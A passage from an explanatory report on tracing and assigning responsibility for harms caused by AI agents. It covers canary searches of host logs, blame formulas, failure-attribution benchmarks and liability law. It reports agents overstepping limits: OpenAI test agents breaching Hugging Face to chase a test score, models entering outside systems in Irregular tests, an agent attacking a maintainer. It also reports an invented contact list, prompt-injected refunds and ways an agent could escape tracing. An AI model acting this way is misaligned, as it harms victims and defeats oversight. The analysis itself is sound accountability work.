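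False matches in the two searches are probably not independent. In the cyber tests, the average unmarked session set off 6.3 of the classifier's 28 detectors at the setting the researchers chose, and some sessions must set off far more. A long session that covers many subjects will tend to match whatever the authority picks. If a tenth of the falsely matched sessions matched again on the second search, 2.3 false matches would remain, and only 20% of all matches would be correct.

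An authority might match by account instead of session because the agent has started a new session between searches. This creates a similar problem, because large customers would repeatedly come under suspicion just for their size. A business with 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of at least one accidental match in each search, and about an 81% chance of matching in both.

A second canary is therefore more useful if it is of a different kind from the first. An exact string is the obvious choice if there is some chance that the deployer doesn't filter what the agent reads. A random code of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values. Even if all 10,000 sessions contained a code in the same format, the chance that any of them matched the planted one would be about 1 in 218,000. The string may never reach the log, but if it does, the match is very unlikely to be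 a coincidence.

The match proves only that a session read the content. A search engine's AI crawler might have read the same page, or a maintainer's own assistant might have read it when asked to summarise the thread. A similar problem arose when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. The hosts blocked those requests, but a request full of the attacker's commands could easily resemble the attack in a search of the hosts' logs. A narrow time window excludes analysis done days later. Giving each visitor a different string, or placing the string where only an intruder could reach it, rules out most of the other innocent readers.

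### Agents beyond the search

The protocol doesn't work if the deployer runs the model on their own computers, because there are no host records to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case and argue that most capable agents use hosted models, because running a strong model privately is expensive and the best ones are available only from their developers. That argument is reasonable for most deployers but weaker for determined attackers, who have the most reason to pay the extra cost. An intruder could run an open-weight model privately, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines for forensic work after the hosted models refused to help.

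Agents that use several hosts, as MJ Rathbun did, are also harder to trace. A canary in a GitHub comment would have reached only the host whose model read that comment, so the authority would have had to ask every host, and each extra host adds false matches. Even a correct match might lead to an account used for summarising web pages, while the model that planned the harmful act ran somewhere else. Repeated canaries could identify several of the accounts, provided the agent kept reading what the authority wrote.

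The account may also belong to someone other than the culprit. If hidden instructions on a web page have hijacked an agent, the search will correctly find the agent's deployer, who may be the attacker's first victim. The host can still stop the agent, and the logged input may include the instructions that hijacked it.

### When the host investigates itself

Chocron and colleagues assume in every version of the protocol that the host searches honestly, which is reasonable for a first design. But a host is rarely neutral. An attack through its service may mean that its safeguards failed, and the account it finds may belong to a valued customer or, as in the Hugging Face case, to the host itself.

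A canary planted in Hugging Face's servers might have shortened the search considerably, but only if OpenAI had searched the records of its own internal tests, because the agents were running in one, with the usual safeguards switched off. A company could easily search its customers' sessions and forget, or decline, to search its own experiments. An honest answer of "no match" would then be misleading. Any agreement between hosts and an authority would need to explicitly cover internal training and testing runs.

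OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection. Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI by then, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI has since revised its account publicly. Its statement of 21 July described one of the two models as "pre-release", but an update a week later called it a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. The update also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that dated corrections like these are a strength, because they preserve what a company knew and when, and that changing the story silently would be the failure. But outsiders could not have discovered the model's status or the four accounts on their own, particularly since nobody else had ever used the model.

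Independent investigators can help, but they too depend on the host. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used free access to its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report beyond its general scope and terms. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. These disclosures make the report more credible, but they also show that OpenAI gave access voluntarily. Another company could refuse unless the law required it to give access.

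An authority could partly test a host's honesty by opening an ordinary account, running a harmless agent on it, planting canaries for that agent and asking the host to search its records for them. The authority would already know which account was correct, so repeated failures to return it would show that the host's searches were careless or incomplete. This test would not expose a host that searched its customers' sessions faithfully but left out its own, because an outsider cannot place a test agent inside the company's private experiments.

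## Dividing responsibility when several agents and companies contributed

OpenAI trained and hosted the models that attacked Hugging Face and also ran the test, so finding the account largely settled which company was responsible. With other agents, a different company fills each role, and investigators who know everyone involved may still have to decide how much each contributed.

Suppose a company uses an agent to order office equipment, and the model misreads a request for 10 laptops and orders 1,000. The deployer's software should have flagged the unusually large order, and the purchasing service (the tool provider) should have held any flagged order until a person approved it. Neither safeguard worked. The order would have been held only if both had worked, so either failure alone was enough to let it through.

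There are three faults: the model's error (M), the deployer's missing flag (D) and the tool provider's missing hold (T). The harm follows this rule:

harm = M and (D or T)

### Three rules applied to the same order

Under the but-for test, a fault is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Only M passes this test, because without M there would have been no bad order. Without D, the order would have been flagged, but the service would have ignored the flag and shipped the laptops. Without T, the service would have held a flagged order, but it would never have received a flag, so the laptops would still have shipped.

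Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace this yes-or-no answer with a degree:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own fault became decisive. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. In the laptop case, M is already decisive and has a degree of 1. D and T each become decisive once somebody repairs the other, so for each of them k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

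The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture. To divide responsibility for a harm, an analyst adds the faults one at a time in every possible order and notes which fault's addition is enough to produce the harm in each.

| Order in which the faults are added | Fault that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| M, D, T | D |
| M, T, D | T |
| D, M, T | M |
| D, T, M | M |
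| T, M, D | M |
| T, D, M | M |

M completes the harm in four of the six orders, and D and T in one each. The general formula for fault i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of faults that doesn't include i. The number of faults is n, and v(S) is 1 if the faults in S would together cause the harm and 0 if they wouldn't. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the faults in S come before i, and the second is the change in v when i is added to S.

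| Fault | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error (M) | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Deployer's missing flag (D) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Tool provider's missing hold (T) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

### What each rule is good for

The but-for test identifies any single fix that would have prevented the harm. It is a poor guide to fault when two parties fail at once, because each can truthfully say that its own safeguard would have made no difference.

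The result also depends on how the safeguards fit together. Suppose the flag and the hold had been independent, so that either alone would have stopped the order. The harm would then have required all three faults, and each would be a but-for cause with a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3. The deployer did the same thing in both versions, but its Shapley share doubles in this one because its safeguard would have worked on its own. An investigator therefore needs to know how the system was supposed to work before dividing responsibility.

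The degree of responsibility is better for showing how close each party came to being decisive. It also fits people's intuitions fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which a version of Chockler and Halpern's model predicted more accurately than a simple counterfactual model how people assigned responsibility within a group. This is evidence more of how people judge responsibility than of how they should. The degrees also can't be used as shares of a bill, since they add up to 2 in the laptop case.

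Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew. Suppose the deployer was 90% sure that the purchasing service held flagged orders. If the model then makes its error, the deployer's degree of blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. If the deployer had known that the hold was broken, its degree of blame would be only 0.5, because a flag would have achieved nothing by itself. Most people would surely judge the deployer more harshly in the second case, for using an ordering system it knew was unsafe. To capture that, an investigator would have to list the decision to use the system as a separate fault.

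Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, so they suit compensation. If the laptops cost $60,000 to return, the developer owes $40,000 and the other two companies owe $10,000 each. Under joint liability, a court may instead let the victim recover everything from one of them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that combines the two approaches, using the Shapley value to distribute blame within Chockler and Halpern's kind of model.

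All three rules start from an existing list of faults. Whether a missing hold belongs on that list depends on what the purchasing service had promised, which no formula can determine. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) treats assigning blame as only one stage of accountability. The responsible party also has to explain and justify what it did, and the remedy may be a corrected process rather than a payment. The useful finding for correcting the process is that both safeguards were broken, however responsibility is divided.

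### Agents that act over time

In the laptop case, each fault is either present or absent. A real run may have dozens of steps, and each agent's action changes what the others see and do next.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to divide blame using a multi-agent Markov decision process, a model in which the situation changes at each step depending on what all the agents do and partly on chance. The agents share a goal, and the blame to divide is the gap between the result they can expect and the best they could have achieved together. To find one agent's share, an investigator asks how much the expected result would improve if that agent, alone or with others, had followed a better strategy throughout.

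They show that the Shapley value can give agents a bad incentive here, because an agent that improves its behaviour may receive more blame. An invented example with two companies shows how:

| | Before | After the deployer adds its own check |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Loss if only the tool provider does its best | $0 | $9,000 |
| Loss if only the deployer does its best | $8,000 | $8,000 |
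| Loss if both do their best | $0 | $0 |
| Deployer's Shapley share | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Tool provider's Shapley share | $9,000 | $4,000 |

At first the deployer relies on the tool provider's check, which is broken. The deployer then adds a weak check of its own that bypasses the provider's. This lowers the expected loss by $1,000, but it also means that repairing the provider's check would no longer help, so much of the blame moves to the deployer. A deployer that expected to pay its Shapley share would be better off not adding its own check.

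Triantafyllou and his co-authors found that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame. They propose a rule that avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned. In a 2022 follow-up, they also considered how an agent might manipulate its own degree of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, for instance, an agent whose single error causes the harm has a degree of 1, but if it makes two errors, either of which would have caused the harm, its degree for each can be 1/2.

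### Why the counterfactuals are hard to estimate

For a real incident, investigators have to find out what would have happened if one step had gone differently. The most direct way is to run the agents again from that step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that keeps a run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the model make that decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. The software repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the original.

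Shah's example is a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before it, even though it looks like the source of the error.

Chance makes replays hard to interpret. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at a randomness setting of zero, so one replay is weak evidence. Estimating the rate of bad outcomes to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 replays per step. Rerunning an early decision also reruns every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important because the later decision that mattered came out differently in the replay. Shah addresses this by picking the latest step at which a new decision still measurably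 changes the outcome, which is the last point at which the agent could have rescued the run.

When a harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong, testing each while holding the other fixed makes both look fully responsible. Shah's software therefore also estimates Shapley values. On an artificial problem with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, it estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, compared with exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0. A 20-step run has more than a million combinations of steps to hold fixed or redraw, so the software samples orders of the steps at random instead of trying them all.

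Shah validated the method only on small artificial problems of this kind, and used simulated tools because replaying a run with real ones could issue the refund again. An attack on another company is much harder to replay because the victim will have repaired its servers, and the model may be available only to its developer, as the research prototype in the Hugging Face case was. The developer may then be the only company able to run the test, even though it has the most to lose from the result.

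### Finding the faulty agent and step in a log

Investigators who can't replay a run can still read its log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read the logs for them. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions about the real world. An algorithm assembled all the teams except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with specialised jobs such as browsing the web.

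Three human experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the "decisive error", meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This resembles a but-for test but is easier to satisfy, because it assumes the agents act correctly after the corrected step. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. The labelling took the experts 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

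Zhang and colleagues tested three methods of finding the error with GPT-4o: giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it reported an error, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. On average, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was best for naming the step, at 14.2%. Accuracy fell close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

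Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) argue in *BLADE* that tracing where information came from is not enough, because an agent may pass on somebody else's mistake or misread a correct result. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer.

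BLADE works in three stages:

1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. For each step, it checks up to two of these handoffs to see whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, repeated one or repaired one.
3. It gives these findings and the full log to a model that picks the decisive step. The model may choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

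Jev, the model that makes these judgments, chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. The table shows results on Who&When for tests in which the judge isn't given the right answer to the team's question. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Guo and colleagues.

| Judge and method | Algorithm-built teams: agent | Algorithm-built teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
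|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Jev, whole log | 64.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| Jev, halving | 59.5% | 45.2% | 56.9% | 31.0% |
| Jev, BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

Most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from the judge and the way it answers. Showing Jev the whole log raised step accuracy on the algorithm-built teams from 13.5% to 50.0%, and BLADE added another 4 percentage points. On the hand-built team, BLADE tied with the old method of halving the log.

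Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on runs in which researchers had planted an error. Among runs that used Magentic-One, it found the right step in 80.9% of those with planted errors and 31.0% of those that failed naturally. Planted errors are probably easier to find because they stand out from an otherwise sound run. In 636 of 811 planted-error runs, the logs also contained leftover records that could reveal the altered step, and Guo and colleagues had to remove these records before testing. The 31.0% figure is more relevant to a real incident, where an accuser who relied on the method would name the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

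Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, but less informative. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still be scored as naming the right agent, because the same agent acted at both the wrong step and the correct one. The step often matters more for dividing responsibility between companies, because one of an agent's steps may contain the model's own bad reasoning while another follows a bad instruction from the deployer or a false result from a tool.

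These methods may be more useful to a deployer deciding which agent to repair first than to someone assigning blame for a single incident. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the hand-built team's logs. But the methods were often wrong about particular runs, so they aren't a fair basis for judging a company accused over one incident.

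### Experts who name different steps

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step of 289 failed runs. They disagreed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. An expert who expected the agents to search the web first would fault a step that another expert would accept because they were happy for the agents to start by writing code.

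According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking all but one answer as wrong. They propose ranking steps by how many experts fault them. The experts who labeled Who&When instead discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, which hides how contestable those labels were. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't fully excuse the early methods, since some did worse than random guessing at the same labels. It also means that if one expert reads a log and names a company as responsible, the company could quite possibly find another expert who names somebody else.

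Even a fixed definition can favor one company over another. Under the Who&When rule, the failure is traced to the earliest decisive error, while under Shah's it is traced to the last point at which the agent could have rescued the run. If a model makes a mistake at step 2 and the deployer's reviewing agent misses a good chance to catch it at step 8, the failure is traced to step 2 under the first rule and step 8 under the second. Two companies could each commission an honest analysis and get a favorable result by using different rules.

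### Harm without a single faulty agent

Sometimes no single agent caused the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,600 logs from teams of agents, which found that poor coordination and flaws in a system's design did as much harm as errors by individual models. If investigators use a method that can only attribute a failure to one of the agents, they can't use it to identify the person who designed the team as responsible.

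*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three reasons why investigators may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete. They may be complete but too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, which the report calls "diffuse causation". Better records can help with the first two problems, but a diffuse harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

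Their example is an online marketplace where several sellers' agents set prices. Nobody tells the agents to collude, but each learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. Suppose there are four sellers and the high price holds as long as any three keep to it. No single seller is then a but-for cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/4. These figures measure each seller's causal contribution but don't show that anyone did wrong. If each agent's pricing was reasonable on its own, the fault may lie in the instruction to maximise profit or in the marketplace's failure to watch for matching prices.

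A 2025 case shows how an error can become harder to attribute as it spreads. In AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. O3's invention was very likely a but-for cause of the wasted time. Sonnet's file may have been another, and the set-up also let agents create shared files without recording what they were based on. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have made the empty file easier to recognise.

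When agents belong to different organisations, each may have a complete log of its own agents but no way to link it to the others' logs. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identifiers for agents, signed records from each participant and a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A signature commits an organisation to its version of events but doesn't prove that version is true. Reid and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance who will answer for each part of a system, so that accountability doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive step afterwards.

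*Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which the rules produce a result that few people would accept. An agent destroyed its owner's email set-up at someone else's request, and Shapira and colleagues named five candidates for blame: the agent, the requester, the owner, the framework's developers and the model's provider. They use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, which rules out the agent. If a different choice by any one of the other four would have prevented the damage, each is a but-for cause, with a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/4. The person who made an improper request gets the same values as the developers of permissive software, because none of the rules accounts for intent or for how easily each party could have acted differently.

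Dividing responsibility also requires knowing how large the harm was. Shapira and colleagues write in their discussion that the agent deleted the owner's entire mail server, but in their introduction they describe what appears to be the same case as an agent disabling its email client. The owner could presumably set up a client again, while deleting the server might have destroyed messages. A party may have contributed to one of these harms but not the other.

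Another of their cases shows why agents that check each other may add little protection. Two agents correctly identified an email as fraudulent, but both relied on a Discord account that the sender claimed to have compromised. If the sender really had compromised it, both agents could have made the same mistake. If either agent's approval had been enough to cause harm, neither approval would have been a but-for cause, and each agent's deployer could have blamed the other.

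### The tests run with Irregular

In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests run with the evaluator Irregular. When a developer works with an evaluator, one company supplies the model and another may build the environment it runs in, whereas OpenAI did both in the Hugging Face case. How responsibility divides between the two companies depends on who was supposed to keep the model inside the test.

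Three possible faults are enough to show this: the model attacks a system that isn't one of its targets (M), the evaluator leaves open a route from the test to the internet (E), and the developer fails at its own part of the set-up, for example by supplying the wrong list of permitted targets (V). These are assumptions for the arithmetic, not findings about what Meta, Google or Irregular did.

| Assumed arrangement | Harm occurs if | Evaluator's Shapley share, counting faults | Evaluator's Shapley share, counting companies |
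|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evaluator controlled the boundary | M and E | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either company's safeguard would have been enough | M and E and V | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both companies' safeguards had to work | M and (E or V) | 1/6 | 0 |

The same open route to the internet can thus leave the evaluator with anything from half of the responsibility to none. The last column differs because M and V both belong to the developer. If the faults are counted separately, the developer gets two shares, one for each fault. If each company is counted as a single party, the evaluator's share in the last arrangement is zero, because the developer's faults would have caused the harm without the evaluator's. The evaluator isn't a cause there under the but-for test either, but its degree of responsibility is still 1/2. A company that wants to reduce its share therefore has a reason to dispute whether to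 count faults or companies, as well as what happened.

The companies could also dispute whether M was a fault. If the model's instructions described everything it could reach as part of the exercise, the model followed them, and the fault lies with whoever wrote them. If its written reasoning shows that it recognised a real company's system and carried on, the case against the developer is much stronger. The outside companies presumably had some weakness that let the model in, and adding that to the list would give the victims a share of the responsibility too. Most people would object, because a company with imperfect security hasn't agreed to take part in a test.

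The best evidence on these points would be the written test plan, the list of permitted targets, the settings of the test environment and the model's transcripts. A company's claim that its partner misconfigured the test is weaker evidence, since the company would have reason to make it whether or not it was true. An admission of its own mistake would be more persuasive. If the test plan named which company was responsible for blocking internet access and which was responsible for checking the block before the test began, it would settle much of the argument in advance.

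## How the law assigns an agent's acts

A court has to decide a case even when the evidence is incomplete. In an ordinary civil claim, the victim must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If one of two companies' agents wiped a database and both are equally likely to have done it, the probability for each is 50%, so the victim loses against both companies. Courts have made exceptions in such situations, mostly in cases about guns and medicines.

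### Several wrongdoers, or one that nobody can identify

Joint and several liability covers the easiest case, in which the victim knows who contributed. The victim can recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the others. In the laptop case, the victim could collect all $60,000 from the tool provider, although its Shapley share was only $10,000. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the tool provider, not the victim, would bear the developer's share. California voters limited the rule in 1986, so that in injury claims each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as distress or damage to reputation. If that limit applied to an attack like MJ Rathbun's, a court would have to work out each party's share.

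The rule doesn't help a victim who can't tell which of two suspects did it, but alternative liability sometimes does. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and because neither could, both were liable for the full loss. The doctrine usually applies only if every suspect acted wrongfully and all of them are in court.

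Two AI developers could meet those conditions if both had run badly contained tests in the same week, agents from both had probed the same database, and no surviving log showed which one got in. The developers whose models MJ Rathbun used would not meet them. One of them presumably trained the model that drafted the attack, but selling access to a general-purpose model isn't careless in the way that shooting towards a person is. The doctrine works even less well for an unknown deployer, because the suspects would be every customer whose agent was active at the time, and nearly all of them did nothing wrong.

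Market-share liability drops the requirement to have every suspect in court. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that was linked to cancer in their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and Judith Sindell couldn't find out which one made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills. The court later confirmed that the plaintiff bears the share of any company missing from the case.

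Suppose an unidentified agent causes $100,000 of damage, and the victim sues three developers that account for 40%, 25% and 15% of model use. If each paid in proportion to its share, the victim would recover $80,000. But DES manufacturers used a common formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Models differ in their safeguards, yet a careful developer with 40% of the market would pay more than a reckless one with 15%. It's also unclear whether to measure use by accounts, model calls or hours of agent activity, and none of these would count agents on private computers. Copies of one open-weight model are as alike as DES pills, but in that case the developer is already known, and the host and deployer are not.

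Courts may also see less need for such a rule when the evidence still exists. The evidence in *Sindell* had disappeared over decades, whereas an agent's host may still have the session on file. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is a more promising precedent. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required the staff who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. A similar rule would push hosts to search their records. Victims can already sue a "Doe" defendant, a placeholder for someone they can't yet name, and ask the court to order a host to identify the account holder. That works only if the victim knows which host to ask and the host has kept the records.

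### Whether a company answers for its agent's wrongdoing

Identifying the company behind an AI agent doesn't automatically make that company liable for the agent's acts. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable no matter how carefully it had trained that person. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule, called *respondeat superior*, doesn't extend to AI agents. The rule makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by someone else, and an agent isn't a legal person who can commit one. The main federal hacking law poses a similar problem because it covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without permission.

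Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless and that this caused the break-in. Weil thinks its best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but he doubts that this was clearly unreasonable, since testing a less restricted model has benefits. He wrote this within days of OpenAI's admission, and the company later disclosed better evidence for a plaintiff in its technical report: staff had seen agents misusing Artifactory on 27 June and let the test continue.

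Weil also considers what would happen if the law gave agents duties of their own. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil puts the Hugging Face attack in the first group because the agents were pursuing the test score that OpenAI had set as their goal. An agent following a goal that its developer never intended would be more like the bouncer who left his post. The developer would then escape liability in just the cases where its training had gone most wrong, which would be an odd result.

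He prefers strict liability, the rule that makes keepers of wild animals pay for any harm the animals do, however careful the keepers were. This would spare victims from having to prove what reasonable care means in a new field, but they would still have to find out whose agent harmed them.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to borrow from agency law when dealing with an AI agent's contracts and statements to customers, and to ask whether the deployer authorised what the agent did. The deployer can give authority through instructions or settings, or by giving outsiders good reason to believe that the agent has it. A deployer can also ratify an act by knowingly accepting its benefits afterwards. A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and held the airline liable for the chatbot's false statements about bereavement fares.

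MJ Rathbun's deployer had told it to respond to comments without asking first, which probably authorised replies but not necessarily a personal attack. The deployer left the agent running for six more days, which might suggest ratification, though it's hard to see what benefit the deployer accepted.

Developers can be held responsible for an agent's acts alongside deployers or instead of users. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants for employers. In March 2026, another court temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from logging into Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had asked Comet to shop for them, but the court thought Amazon would probably show that Comet also needed Amazon's permission. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the case has since gone to a federal appeals court.

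### Who the statutes name

| Law | Parties it names | Help for a victim who lacks evidence | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers, among others | No right to compensation | In force, but most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers, and sometimes importers or distributors | Disclosure of evidence and presumptions | Due in national law by 9 December 2026, for products put on the market or into service after that date |
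| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes one defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Under the AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If a company builds an agent on another developer's model and sells it under its own brand, the company is the agent's provider and the other developer is the model's provider. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers, so MJ Rathbun's owner might have had no duties under the Act.

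Article 25 turns a deployer into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A recruitment firm that configured a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could fall under the last of these. The original provider would no longer be the provider of the modified system, but would have to supply information and reasonable help unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties have been postponed, so Article 25 will have little practical effect until they apply.

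The Act also excludes most research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not have covered OpenAI's research prototype. But the exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a test that escaped into the real world. The Act doesn't entitle victims to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

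The revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving fault. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

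These presumptions help to prove what went wrong with a known product, but not whose product it was. When a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, one provision makes a distributor liable if it doesn't name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. That might help with an agent from an app store, but not with one that appears on someone's server without their permission.

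The Directive would also not have covered the main incidents of 2026. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. The damage must be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or data not used only for work. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a victim might have no claim against the makers of a framework like OpenClaw.

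Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another company. AB 316 doesn't give the victim a claim, so the victim must still find another law that the defendant broke.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, relied on AB 316 when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI is responsible because it "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which requires knowing access. To meet that requirement, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either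 with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST may have trouble showing that OpenAI's agents harmed it. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but hasn't sued, so LASST bases its claim of injury on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But AB 316 refers to harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST chose to spend its time on the briefings.

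California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Reuters calls the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, Hindustan Times). OpenAI had written that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Bonta responded, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

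The California Attorney General's case doesn't depend on anyone having ordered the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, removed their protections and missed signs of escape. Arguing foreseeability is sensible because AB 316 still lets defendants contest it. The complaint also names 100 Does, which would let the state add other parties later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

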